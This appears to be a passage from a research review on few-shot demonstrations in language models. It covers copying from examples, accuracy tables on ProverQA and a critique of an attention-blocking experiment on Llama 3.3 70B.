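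- **Data extraction:** *ConstructCIE* (2026) covers the extraction of causes from construction accident reports. For Qwen models, text that was not in the report made up at most 3.7% of errors. Most errors came from choosing the wrong words in the right report or taking too many or too few.

The 3.7% is a share of errors, not of all outputs, and it doesn't distinguish text taken from a demonstration from text the model made up. There seems to be no published count of how often GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or a comparable model answers with a name from an unrelated demonstration. There also seems to be no test that changes the task input while keeping the demonstrations fixed and compares such models' complete answers.

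### Whether strong models need demonstrations

If a model can do a task from instructions alone, the user can leave out the demonstrations, so the model cannot copy from them. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that strong models solved mathematics problems as well without worked examples as with them, though weaker models could still benefit from the examples. The strong models tended to ignore the content of the examples, which mainly affected the form of the answer.

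On logic problems, demonstrations helped even when their content seemed not to matter. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) gives these accuracies on the easy part of a test called ProverQA, averaged over five runs:

| Model | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations | All eight altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 63.7% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71.0% | 79.7% | 80.1% |
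| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 92.0% | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 95.0% | 96.0% | 96.2% |

Demonstrations raised accuracy on logic problems by about 15 points for Qwen3.5 2B, which did worst without them, but by only one point for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, which did best. Altering the demonstrations made almost no difference, as with the scrambled passages in earlier experiments. However, a model can ignore whether a demonstration is correct and still copy a name from it, and accuracy on logic problems does not measure such copying.

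Demonstrations can also lower accuracy in a large tuned model. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B classified 58.3% of texts correctly without demonstrations and 55.9% with them. When the researchers blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the demonstrations, accuracy rose to 59.3%. They conclude that the content of the demonstrations lowered accuracy, while the extra length helped.

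The first part of that conclusion is plausible, but the second goes too far. The researchers blocked attention only from the last token, so the tokens of the new text could still take in information from the demonstrations and pass it on. They also tested only one model, with its weights rounded to four bits to save memory. They say that this rounding, rather than the model itself, could be why the demonstrations did harm.
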